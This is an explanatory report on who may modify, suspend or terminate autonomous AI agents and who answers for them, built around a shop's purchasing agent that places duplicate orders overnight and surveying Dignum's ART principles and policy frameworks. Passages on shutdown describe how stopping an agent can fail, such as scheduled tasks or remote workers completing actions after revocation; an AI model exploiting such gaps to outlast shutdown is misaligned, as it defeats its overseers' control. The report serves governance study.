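# Accountability for modifying, suspending and terminating autonomous AI agents: developers, operators and platforms

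## AI agents, the parties around them, and the powers to change or stop them

An AI agent is a computer system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, acting through tools, accounts and other software. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent that keeps a shop in stock checks the inventory, compares prices, places an order, and does the same the next day without anyone asking. Companies sell agents that write software, deal with customers, fill in web forms and move records between business systems. An agent can make a wrong payment, delete the wrong file or send an email it shouldn't have, so somebody needs to be able to change or stop it, and somebody has to answer for what it did. Those can be different people, at companies that have never dealt with each other.

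In this report, accountability means the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. Responsibility is a looser term that means being in charge of something or being a cause of how it turns out.

The line between an AI agent and ordinary software is unclear. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's infocomm regulator, IMDA, notes that there is no agreed definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes only products that can make at least three tool calls on their own, without step-by-step instructions, and can change things on a computer as well as read them. The index covers thirty products.

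### A shop and its purchasing agent

Suppose a shop runs an agent with an ordinary set-up to buy its stock. The agent uses one company's model, which the shop reaches over the internet and pays for by use. The software around the model is open source, and the shop downloaded a free copy, which it runs on a server rented from a cloud company. The agent buys from an online marketplace and pays with a card token, which stands in for the card number and which the card issuer can cancel without replacing the card.

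The model does very little on its own. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, describes a model as something that takes text in and puts text out, with no memory from one call to the next. It can produce a request to use a tool, but it cannot carry the request out. If the shop's model writes "order 20 boxes of printer paper", other software has to place the order.

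The harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, turns the sentence into an order. It calls the model, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply specifies, feeds the result back, and determines when to stop. Some engineers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" only for the loop that runs them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops that distinction, on the ground that a running harness keeps reassembling the scaffold, and uses one term for everything the model needs but does not supply.

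The split between model and harness matters for blame. Hugging Face notes that two products on the same model can behave quite differently because their harnesses are designed differently. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, goes further and treats the model and harness together as the thing to evaluate, since a strong model in a poor harness can do badly at long tasks and be less dependable than a modest model in a careful one. Testing the model alone therefore gives the shop only part of the information it needs about its agent.

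The harness has several parts that different people can alter. The instructions are plain-language text that sets out the model's job and what it must not do. Memory consists of the record of the current run, which the model receives each time the harness calls it, and stored notes that last from one run to the next. Tools are the actions available to the agent, such as searching a catalogue or submitting an order. An agent can also give part of its job to another agent, called a sub-agent. IMDA counts controls and logs as core components too. In the shop's case, a control might require a person to approve any order above $1,000, but this would not stop a stream of $300 orders.

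Credentials are the keys, tokens and passwords that let an agent use an account or service. The shop's agent holds a key for the model, a login for the marketplace and the card token. The issuer of each credential can revoke it, which gives companies that did not help make the agent some control over it.

The last parts are the host computer and the outside services. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank-style compliance application whose parts come from several parties. The company writes the control logic and its own adjustments to the model, which another firm supplies. The agents consult a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations, and all of it runs on a cloud provider's machines. One party rarely controls all these components, and even the shop's much simpler agent depends on five outside parties.

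### Who the parties are

The model developer trains the model and often runs it on its own servers, which lets it change or withdraw the model for every customer at once. The harness author writes the agent software. Both are called "developers" in everyday speech, but their powers differ so much that it helps to specify which one is meant. The operator, here the shop, is the organisation or person that configures an agent and sets it running for a purpose. The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" for roughly this party and "operator" more broadly. The user is whoever gives the agent tasks or relies on its results, such as the employee who keeps the shop's shopping list or a member of the public using a customer-service agent.

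"Platform" can mean either a hosting service that supplies the computer on which the agent runs, or a site or marketplace on which the agent acts. The site or marketplace may have no contract with anyone who built the agent. Governments hold no part of the agent but may be able to give orders to those who do. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) reports that some recent US proposals would authorise officials to order an emergency shutdown.

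Other writers divide the parties differently. IMDA separates model developers, platform providers, tooling providers, the firms that build the agent system, deployers and end users. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on whether the law of agency fits AI, focuses on who steers the agent. The trainer sets the model's weights, the host sets system instructions, another developer adds prompts and tools, and the user types a request. These can conflict, and a developer's safety instructions override the user's. The paper classes the websites an agent visits as third parties, whom the law should protect from the agent. That is fair but incomplete, because these websites also have powers of their own, such as a marketplace's power to close an account.

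One firm may fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, writes its harness and hosts the virtual computer it works on, which leaves the customer as operator and user. A company that builds and uses an agent in-house is both harness author and operator. Responsibilities are more divided with Breeze, a tool from the software firm HubSpot that businesses use to assemble their own agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither side fully controls or sees the other's contribution. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and its customer cannot inspect the model, which comes from OpenAI. Most products in the index also rely on another company's model. At the end of 2025, only the leading American labs and the Chinese developers ran their own models, and nearly everyone else depended on the GPT, Claude or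 Gemini families.

### Modifying, suspending and terminating

Modifying an agent means changing how it behaves once it is in use, through its model, instructions, tools, memory or permissions. Rewriting an instruction takes a minute, but retraining a model is a large project for its developer. IMDA therefore suggests a light review for small changes to prompts and a full review for a new model or a change in autonomy.

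Correcting an output leaves the agent unchanged. If the shop cancels a mistaken order, the agent is just as likely to place another. A correction is easy to mistake for a change to the agent because it makes the visible problem go away.

An agent can also be modified without anyone deciding to modify it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments, or whose tool supplier rewrites the descriptions of its tools. The agent can then do more, although its operator has released no new code. The paper recommends fresh approval for such changes.

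Suspending an agent means reversibly stopping it from acting. A good suspension saves the agent's progress. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a pause captures the state of the run and holds it until a stated condition is met or a time limit expires, and the agent then continues from where it stopped. Someone also has to decide whether to restart the agent. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, requires a clear basis for recovery and bars the directory that lists available agents from reactivating a suspended one on its own.

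Under the definitions here, a party that revokes one of an agent's permissions has modified the agent, although the effect can look like suspension. If the card issuer cancels the shop's token, the agent can no longer buy anything unless the marketplace account has a second card on file. But the agent is still running, and it may retry every few minutes, fill the basket, or message the supplier about the failed payment. Whether revoking the permission is enough depends on what else the agent can access.

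Operators cannot assume that they will be able to pause an agent. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they surveyed. Four others, which act autonomously, had no documented stop option. On some business platforms, operators can only stop every agent or withdraw the deployment altogether, even when just one agent is misbehaving. The survey relied on public documents, so a few of these products may have controls that their makers have not publicly described.

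Terminating an agent means shutting it down permanently, along with its copies, credentials and scheduled tasks. This takes more than closing the program. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) distinguishes an agent's lasting identity from the instance that is currently running. If only the instance is stopped, a scheduled task may later start another with the same accounts and authority.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an operator who takes every step that seems necessary to stop an agent's task. The agent has already placed a message in a remote queue and made a reservation with a provider. The operator then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the token that started it, and sees the local process exit. All three observations are accurate, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation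 into a real transaction. Revoking the token does not prevent this if the provider never checks it again before completing the transaction.

Their remedy has two steps: retire the agent's authority at its source, then have each outside service set up its own barrier against anything that still relies on that authority. They tested this without live services. An already scheduled action went through in the two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in the one that only retired the authority. It failed in the two runs that added the barrier. Where evidence is missing, the protocol returns "indeterminate" and does not count the shutdown as complete. The barrier needs the outside service's cooperation, so by this account an operator acting alone often cannot be sure it has terminated its agent.

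*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's point that stopping an agent may require intervening on each of its sub-agents, and proposes credentials that all stop working when the principal revokes the one they derive from. The paper favors narrowing an agent's scope over terminating it where termination would cause heavy losses. Logs and order records should survive termination, because without them nobody can later establish what the agent did.

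Retiring a model is different from terminating an agent that uses it. When a model developer withdraws an old model, the shop's agent may fail at its next call or carry on with a replacement, in which case the developer has modified the agent, not terminated it. If the shop's harness accepts any model, as some do, the shop could switch to a rival's model within the hour. The shop can also terminate its agent while the model goes on serving everyone else.

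### Twelve duplicate orders an hour

One evening the shop's agent starts ordering the same goods 12 times an hour at $300 an order, or $3,600 an hour. If nobody checks for ten hours, the shop will have spent $36,000.

The cause could lie in the harness or the model, and the two would look the same from the marketplace. UNU lists repeated actions after an interruption among the known failures of long-running agents, so the harness may have restarted, lost the record of the purchase and bought again. IMDA describes another possibility, in which a model outputs a made-up inventory figure and later steps reorder based on it.

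| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The shop (operator) | Nearly everything, in its logs, order history and card statement, once somebody looks | Stop the program, rewrite the instructions, remove the credentials, ask for refunds |
| The shop's employee (user) | Too many boxes, some days later | Raise the alarm, or stop the agent if the shop has provided a way |
| Model developer | The text passing through its model, among that of all its other customers | Cut off the shop's access, or change the model for everyone |
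| Harness authors | Nothing, until someone reports a bug | Publish a fix, which the shop must install |
| Cloud company (hosting platform) | A server running normally | Switch the server off |
| Marketplace (platform acted upon) | The same order from the same account every five minutes | Hold or refuse orders, block the account |
| Card issuer | The same charge every five minutes | Decline the charges, cancel the token |
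| Government | Nothing, until someone complains | Order another party to act, where the law allows |

The central problem is that the parties best able to notice a fault, stop the agent and take responsibility for it are often different. The marketplace has the best view of the duplicate orders, but some shops do want twelve identical deliveries, and it cannot check the stockroom. The cloud company could end the spending in seconds but has no reason to suspect a problem. The harness developers may have written the bug but cannot access the shop's copy. The shop has the most power to intervene and the clearest duty to do so, since the agent is buying on its behalf, but its staff are asleep. Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a given way of stopping an AI system, and note that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the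 technology. An effective order to stop therefore has to draw on what someone knows about the incident and reach the party that can act on it. Staufer and colleagues see the same division across the wider market, in a chain of suppliers where "no single entity bears clear responsibility".

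## How Dignum's framework and later ones assign responsibility

Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist now at Umeå University in Sweden, was writing about chains of this kind in 2017, years before companies sold agents built on language models. She proposed that AI should follow the principles of accountability, responsibility and transparency (ART). The University of Edinburgh still teaches these principles, which help identify who should answer for what an agent did. They give much less guidance on who may change the agent or switch it off, and later frameworks from governments and companies provide only part of what is missing.

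### ART as Dignum first defined it

In *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum (2017) asked how a machine should deal with a moral dilemma. Her main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and an observer can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. She uses it to represent choices that a self-driving car or a rescue robot might face. Such a dilemma can arise when the machine works as intended but every option is bad. The shop's duplicate orders are a malfunction, so applying ART to them extends it slightly beyond dilemmas of this kind.

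Early in the paper, accountability means that people can derive a decision from the algorithms and data behind it, including the values and social norms the machine used. Transparency means that they can inspect those algorithms and data and find out where the data came from. Responsibility means that a clear chain links the agent's decision to the user, owner, manufacturer, developer and anyone else whose actions contributed, even when the AI system is the direct cause of what happened.

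Dignum later gives definitions that are closer to everyday speech. Accountability now concerns answerability, blameworthiness and liability. Responsibility has the broad sense introduced earlier, which covers both whoever is in charge and whoever causes the result, and these can be different people. The shop was in charge of its purchasing agent, but if the harness restarted and lost the record of the first purchase, the cause was a bug that somebody else wrote. Under Dignum's definition, the shop and the bug's author are both responsible, and the definition gives no way to weigh one's responsibility against the other's.

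In the shop's case, the chain of responsibility starts with the employee who put printer paper on the shopping list and runs through the shop's owner, the harness authors and the model developer. Because the chain lists contributors, it includes the harness authors, who could not have stopped the agent that night, and omits the card issuer, which could have. Even a complete chain would therefore be a poor guide to whom to call to stop an agent.

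### Four ways of placing a decision

Dignum then turns to who takes the decision in the first place, and describes four possible arrangements.

Under human control, a person or group is responsible for the decision. This arrangement ranges from an autopilot, which steers while a human supervises, to a "guardian angel", which watches over a human who steers. Designers have to make sure that the person knows enough about the situation when they need to intervene. In Dignum's summary table, this arrangement delegates accountability, responsibility and transparency to the user. The shop's agent works like the autopilot, but its supervisor is asleep while it runs.

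Under regulation, the agent's environment makes the wrong action impossible. Dignum's example is a smart highway whose infrastructure controls the vehicles on it. The shop could get a similar effect by setting a daily limit of $1,000 on its card. The card issuer would accept three orders of $300 and decline the fourth, so the night would cost the shop $900 instead of $36,000. Accountability and responsibility lie with institutions, and the agent needs little moral reasoning. Dignum does not specify which institution answers for a badly chosen limit, which could be the shop that chose it or the issuer that enforces it.

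An artificial moral agent weighs the moral and social consequences of its decisions and can explain those decisions in moral terms. Dignum's table assigns accountability to such a system because it explains its decision, and responsibility because it deliberates. A purchasing agent of this type might consider whether placing a twelfth identical order in an hour is a fair use of its employer's money.

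The last arrangement is random choice, in which the machine leaves the decision to chance. The argument for it is that if choosing either of two bad options is wrong, the machine can avoid deliberately choosing one. Dignum holds that neither accountability nor responsibility is possible in this case. That is hard to accept as it stands, because somebody decided to build in the random choice, and Dignum's own chain of responsibility would lead to that person.

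In her text, Dignum describes the algorithmic approach to machine decisions as responsible but not accountable, because a machine-learning program can cause a decision without being able to explain it. Her table, however, lists the artificial moral agent as both responsible and accountable. These statements are consistent only if accountability here means the ability to give an explanation, which a moral agent has by definition and an ordinary machine-learning program may lack.

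Dignum contrasts the unexplained algorithm with chief executives who said they were accountable for their companies' decisions but not responsible for fraud. The comparison shows that accountability is weak when it consists only of explaining. An executive who has to answer for a fraud can lose a job or go to prison, but an AI purchasing agent that flawlessly explains 120 duplicate orders loses nothing, and the shop has still lost money.

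### From responsible machines to responsible people

Dignum reworded the principles within months. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2017), a paper for the journal of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), defines accountability as the need to explain and justify decisions and actions to partners, users and others with whom the system interacts. Unlike the earlier version, this definition specifies who is owed an explanation, and it no longer mentions blame or liability. For the purchasing agent, those owed an explanation include the shop's staff and the marketplace, but perhaps not a supplier whose bill the shop can no longer pay.

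The definition of responsibility changed more. It now refers both to the role of people and to the capability of AI systems to answer for a decision and identify errors. A few months earlier, answering for decisions had been part of accountability, so the two ideas now overlap more. The definition of transparency expanded to cover how a system learns as well as how it decides, and who governs its data. Dignum repeated all three definitions almost word for word the next year in Delft Design for Values' *The ART of AI Design* (2018), a post on a university website.

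In the ITU paper, Dignum still does not rule out that a machine could be responsible. She asks who is to blame if a self-driving car harms a pedestrian, and her candidates are the builders of the hardware and software, the authorities that allowed the car on the road, the owner who adjusted its settings, and the car itself. She also writes that no system can be truly intelligent if it cannot understand responsibility.

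Two years later, Dignum (2019) no longer treated the car as a candidate for responsibility. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a book with the same main title as the earlier work, states that responsibility "can never lie with the AI system", because a system is a tool that people build for a purpose. Dignum also rejects legal personhood for AI, which the European Parliament had raised. AI systems act for companies and people, who already have legal personhood, and she considers that sufficient to deal with any legal questions about what the systems do.

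Dignum's book keeps the chain of responsibility and adds more parties to it. If an AI system refuses somebody a mortgage, she asks whether responsibility lies with the developer of the algorithm, the suppliers of the data, the legislator who authorised such systems, or the user who accepted the machine's decision. She concedes that distributing responsibility correctly is not simple. Broadly, she says researchers and developers should base their designs on human values, and users and owners should uphold an unbroken chain of responsibility for what the system does. This leaves much unsettled about how a shop and the people who wrote its harness should divide responsibility.

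In her 2022 keynote, also titled *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum warns against treating responsible AI as a way to give machines responsibility and relieve people of it. She argues that people and organisations must take on more responsibility, both for what an AI application does and for their own decision to use AI in a given setting. By this reasoning, the shop is responsible for leaving an agent alone all night with a payment card, even if the fault lies in the model.

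The change also matters for termination, because if a machine could bear responsibility, its owner might delete it and consider the matter closed. When only people can be responsible, deleting the agent is a repair, and the people in the chain of responsibility still have to explain their actions.

*Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), a study of industrial projects, separates accountability from responsibility more neatly than Dignum does. It links accountability to outsiders who can ask for reasons, and responsibility to the developer's own sense of duty, whereas Dignum's chain of responsibility also extends to other people. The University of Edinburgh's 2026 course slides describe accountability as an actor who has to explain, a forum that can ask questions, and consequences the actor may face. The ITU definition leaves out the forum and the consequences, and without them an actor can easily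 ignore a duty to explain.

### ART and the duplicate orders

The owner arrives at eight in the morning, finds 120 orders, and tries to follow ART. The shop owes an explanation to the marketplace its agent dealt with, and to its own staff. It can trace the contributors and read its own logs and the open-source harness, but it cannot look inside the model. It may learn whether the fault was a lost record or an invented inventory figure. These steps are worth taking, and much of this would not happen if nobody had thought about transparency beforehand.

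ART would have been little help at eleven the previous evening. Dignum's principles identify who must answer, but they do not allocate the powers to modify, suspend or terminate an agent. She does not say whether the cloud company may switch off a customer's server on suspicion, whether the model developer should cut off one shop or alter the model for everyone, or when a marketplace should hold an order.

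Dignum states in both of the 2017 papers and in the 2022 keynote that AI systems are "fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users". This describes a situation but does not give anyone a power. It is also untrue of the shop, which owns neither the model nor the server and cannot recall an order that the marketplace has already sent to the warehouse. Dignum immediately qualifies the statement, noting that people will not always be able to direct or predict the consequences when a system adapts to a changing environment.

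Dignum wrote in 2018 that responsible AI is more than ticking ethical boxes in a report or adding features or "switch-off buttons" to a system. She meant that responsibility should shape a system from the start, and that a button added at the end cannot make up for a careless design. She did not object to the buttons themselves. The computer scientists Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz went further the same year in *The Big Red Button Is Too Late*. They argued that emergency stops act only once a system has gone wrong, and that designers should have it test itself continually in simulated situations. A simulated restart might well have exposed the shop's bug. No test finds everything, though, so somebody still has to press the button when a test misses a fault, and Dignum's remark does not specify who.

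Dignum meant ART for designers, so it would be unfair to judge it as an emergency manual. It is part of an approach called Design for Values, in which a team identifies the relevant values, decides how the system will make moral decisions, and turns both into technical requirements. A shop that followed those steps would have to choose between a human approver, a card limit and trust in the agent's judgement, and its choice would settle some of the powers over the agent in advance. ART has designers consider control at a good time, but they have to decide for themselves what form it should take.

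### Roles and norms for agents

In *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum address the new agents directly. They observe that these agents can act continuously and independently once deployed, and that few governance frameworks specify who is responsible for their actions, how to audit them, or when a human should intervene. They look for a remedy in multi-agent systems, a field in which researchers have spent more than thirty years studying programs that pursue their own goals among other programs and people.

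The field's central ideas come from human organisations. A role is a position with certain tasks and powers. A norm is an expectation about what someone in that role ought to do, and an institution is the set of roles, norms and procedures that govern how the parties deal with each other. One paper gives the example of a manager who can ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting but not to the manager's home, because the manager's authority is limited to the role. The paper adds that norms matter most when people break them. People accept that a man may speed when his partner is about to give birth, so hard-coding a norm as an unbreakable rule misses part of how norms work.

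The shop could give its agent the role of buyer, with a norm against ordering the same item twice in a day. This is more precise than telling it to "keep the shop in stock". A sudden rush of customers might justify breaking the norm, so the agent would need some way to recognise an exception or ask about it. According to Dignum and Dignum, most current agents have no such explicit norms, and their makers assume that the model has learned them from its training data. Dignum and Dignum doubt this, partly because violations are rare and varied, which makes them hard to learn from examples.

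They also favour an older design in which the agent keeps an explicit record of its beliefs, its goals and the goals it has committed to. Such an agent can work out when to give up. If it has checked every sensible route for a flight, it stops instead of booking a trip from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome. The purchasing agent would record that the paper was on its way and drop the goal of buying it. However, the design would not prevent every version of the shop's bug. If the restart erased the belief that the order had gone through, even an agent that reasoned correctly would buy the paper again.

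The paper suggests a compromise in which a conventional agent stays in charge and checks results, while a language model handles the practical details of each step. It favors an agent that gets stuck and asks its user over one that always does something, because other agents may act on a bad result and the user may notice only many steps later, when there is a great deal to undo. This preference is reasonable for purchasing, where a late order usually costs less than 120 unwanted ones. The paper is a position paper and reports no trial of the idea.

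Roles would be a natural way to specify who may stop the agent. For example, a company could create a duty manager role with the power to suspend any purchasing agent. Dignum and Dignum do not propose this, and they leave open who defines the norms and whose objectives the system should serve. It is also unclear how this would work across companies, since the shop and its cloud provider share no organisation that could assign roles to both. Dignum (2025), in *Responsible AI and Autonomous Agents*, a keynote abstract from the same year, calls for governance structures and institutional oversight without saying which institution should hold which power.

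### Accountability as a relationship

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, begin with the confusion over what "accountability" means. They cite a review of 217 articles about the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. They then ask what a software agent would need in order to give an account of its actions, or to demand one from another agent. To answer this, they survey how people hold each other to account, and the survey is useful even to readers who don't plan to build such an agent.

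They conclude that accountability is a relationship between one party that gives an account and another that is entitled to demand it. The process usually has three phases: the first party reports on its conduct, the two discuss the report, and the second party reaches a judgment. The judgment can lead to a sanction or to a remedy, such as correcting the error, paying compensation or changing procedures to prevent a repeat. A remedy does not require fault. For example, a contractor who followed every safety rule may not be at fault, but a tribunal can still recommend a new rule.

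Cranefield and Oren also report Lindberg's account of political and financial accountability, which applies when one party gives another the power to make decisions. The party that gave the power may demand reasons for how it has been used, and may take it back if the reasons are not good enough. This account therefore connects the duty to answer with the right to stop an agent, a connection ART lacks. The shop gave its agent the power to spend, so the shop may withdraw it. The card issuer never delegated any purchasing, so its power to cancel the token has to rest on something else, such as its contract with the shop.

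Their survey also includes Fox's distinction between soft and hard accountability in public institutions. Accountability is soft when an institution has to answer questions, and hard only when someone can also impose sanctions or compensation. The version of ART in the ITU paper is soft in this sense.

Cranefield and Oren illustrate the process with an invented earthquake. Robots and drones from several countries deliver supplies, clear debris and rescue the injured, and a human operator sets priorities and can override them. A delivery robot gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route, hits an obstacle that was not on its map, and arrives hours late. The condition of the wounded worsens. The operator questions the robots in turn and learns that the delivery robot was able to request a new aerial survey, but its rules allowed this only if the map was at least a day old, and the map was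 two hours old.

The operator changes the rule so that an hour-old map is enough, sends a drone with the missing supplies, and orders more frequent mapping for a week, which postpones maintenance. A few days later, several mapping drones stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator never consulted a technician about the maintenance. From then on, operators have to consult one.

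The story is fiction, and it assumes robots that answer questions truthfully. In its second half, the operator had the power to modify every machine in the field, used it for good reasons, and caused a new failure. Whoever changes or stops an agent therefore has to answer for that intervention as well, which discussions of responsible AI tend to leave out. If the marketplace had frozen the shop's account on a night when the twelve orders were genuine, the shop would have wanted the marketplace to explain why.

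An account also needs evidence, so Cranefield and Oren want agents to decide before and during a task what to record: the situation at each decision, the options considered, the reasons and the results. They admit that nobody can prove which records will be enough, and that keeping them can raise privacy problems when an agent works for several parties. For the purchasing agent, a log of each restart and order number would probably be enough to identify the cause within minutes.

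The part about sanctions is less convincing for today's agents. The authors expect a rational software agent to put more effort into goals for which it could face a penalty, which assumes the agent has something to lose. The shop cannot fine its purchasing agent or damage its career, so any penalty works, if at all, through the people who run and build it. Dignum's later position therefore seems right that software can supply an account, but a person or a company has to bear the consequences. There is a separate dispute over whether a responsibility gap exists, that is, whether there are harms for which no person can fairly bear the consequences.

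### What the policy frameworks assign

Policy documents tend to start with the ability to intervene, which is where ART stops. They differ in how fully they specify who should have that ability.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, now calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. For the shop, this could mean holding an order, fixing the harness, and removing the agent along with its logins. The principle does not assign these powers to anyone. A neighbouring principle makes "AI actors" accountable according to their roles, but the term is broad enough to include the shop, the harness authors and the model developer, so each could conclude that one of the others held the powers.

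The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes a step closer in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Under its item Manage 2.4, organisations should have mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. They should also assign responsibility for using those mechanisms and make sure that people understand it. The framework does not specify who should be responsible. A small shop could comply in an afternoon by writing down who gets called when spending passes $1,000 and how that person revokes the card token. But an organisation can assign duties only to its own people, so the shop cannot appoint someone at the marketplace and can bind its suppliers only through contracts.

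OpenAI addressed how to divide responsibility between companies in December 2023, when most agents were still prototypes. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and colleagues distinguished the model developer, the "system deployer" that builds and runs the system around the model, and the user who starts an agent and gives it goals. They proposed that deployers make sure users can shut an agent down at any time, either completely or by withdrawing one type of access, such as financial credentials. They also wanted at least one human party to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes.

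This is the clearest allocation in any of the general frameworks, although OpenAI, as a model developer, had an interest in where the duties fell. It works best when a business sells a finished agent to a customer. The shop runs its own harness, so it is both deployer and user and has to provide the switch for itself. Not every company followed the advice, since Staufer and colleagues' survey found autonomous products with no documented stop option.

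Singapore's framework gives the most detail on daily practice. Singapore launched it in January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA issued a revised version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the framework, humans remain accountable, and organisations should clearly define responsibilities internally and with outside vendors. If an outside firm provides or operates the agent, the organisation should consider how far this limits its ability to see what the agent does and to control it.

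IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, which resemble a more detailed version of Dignum's human control. At the first and most cautious level, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent and a human work together, and the human can pause the agent or take over at any moment. At the third, the agent asks for approval only at critical steps. At the fourth, people only observe the agent or audit it afterwards. The choice of level therefore also determines who can suspend the agent and when. IMDA accepts that nobody can watch every agent all the time. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and suggests checking how often human reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since someone who approves everything within two seconds is probably not reviewing the actions.

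Dayos, a Singapore firm that automates business software, allocated responsibility by type of request when it replaced its internal IT help desk with an agent. Before the launch, it scored each type by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent alone once the user confirms the proposed fix. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer has to approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

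The scoring would need an adjustment for the shop. A single $300 order is modest, and the shop can probably return the goods, so the scoring would let the agent handle it alone. Dayos audits a sample of such requests biweekly, which is far too slow for a fault that costs $3,600 an hour. Scoring each type of action does not account for the danger of repeated orders unless somebody also limits their number or total value.

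IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that people run as a personal assistant, fits the shop better. IMDA recommends against using the platform in its default form in systems that handle financial transactions, and against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods. The software around the model should enforce any requirement for human approval, because a model can "forget" an instruction in its prompt. Before the agent goes live, someone should test its restrictions by attempting forbidden actions. If the shop had followed this advice, it would have had a working spending cap and someone supervising the agent overnight, or it would have switched the agent off at closing time.

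IMDA addresses the organisation that deploys the agent, and NIST addresses the organisation that adopts its framework. Neither document can compel a marketplace or a model developer to act. None of the four frameworks is law, unlike the EU AI Act. The table shows which power each framework describes, who holds it, and who has what duty.

| Framework | Power over the agent | Who holds it | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
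| ART (Dignum, 2017, and later versions) | None specified, beyond a general reference to control | "Owners or users", in general terms | People in the chain explain and answer for the agent's decisions |
| Dignum and Dignum | Limits set through roles and norms | Left open | Agents keep to their roles; designers make the norms explicit |
| Cranefield and Oren | Override the agent, change its rules, withdraw delegated power | The party entitled to demand an account | The agent or person who did the task explains it; those who intervene answer for the intervention |
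| OECD principle 1.4 | Override, repair, decommission | Not named | AI actors are accountable according to their roles, under a separate principle |
| NIST Manage 2.4 | Supersede, disengage, deactivate | Whomever the organisation designates | The organisation assigns the responsibility and makes sure people understand it |
| OpenAI's 2023 paper | Shut the agent down, or withdraw one type of access | The user | The deployer provides the means; at least one human party answers for each direct harm |
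| IMDA | Approve, pause, take over | People in the deploying organisation, depending on the level of involvement | The organisation defines responsibilities internally and with vendors, and keeps humans accountable |

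## Whether the power to stop an agent makes a party responsible for it

A framework can specify who may stop an agent without settling who is to blame when nobody does. On the night of the duplicate orders, the cloud company could have switched off the server and the card issuer could have cancelled the token, but few people would hold either of them responsible for the shop's $36,000 loss. One well-known philosophical argument concludes that in some cases of this kind nobody is responsible. Another argument holds that the power to stop a harm creates a duty to stop it, which could make half a dozen companies responsible at once.

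### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn will cause harms for which no person can fairly answer. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict or control what the machine will do once it has learned from its surroundings.
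3. The operator often cannot do so either, because the machine works too fast to follow or has better information than the operator.
4. When such a machine causes harm, therefore, there may be no person who is responsible.

Matthias writes that the operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. People who burn down their house while using a candle are normally responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody using a candle expects that.

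A learning machine upsets this division. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and chooses its route accordingly. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the decision depended on pictures the vehicle took after it landed. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its maker has to permit some.

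He doubts that a human supervisor would help. Nobody can follow a program in real time as it runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building, and a rural clinic that diagnoses lung cancer by machine because it has no pathologist has nobody to check the diagnosis. He also notes that agents work out of their maker's sight, so the maker may not hear of a fault until long afterwards. This fits the developers of the shop's harness well.

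Matthias's argument probably applies to the shop's agent, because the agent's behaviour varies with its stored notes and whatever it reads, and neither the shop nor the model developer can predict everything it will do. The agent differs somewhat from the machines Matthias had in mind, since a language model's weights normally stay fixed while customers use it and the agent does not retrain itself.

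### Giving up control knowingly

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people are responsible only for events they control at the time. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, counters it with the case of a driver who knows they have epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure, and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure but is still responsible, because they knew of the risk, were able to weigh it, and chose to drive.

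According to the chapter, the owner of a self-driving car and a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon are also in this position. Neither can know when or where an accident will happen, but both know what kinds of accident are possible and go ahead.

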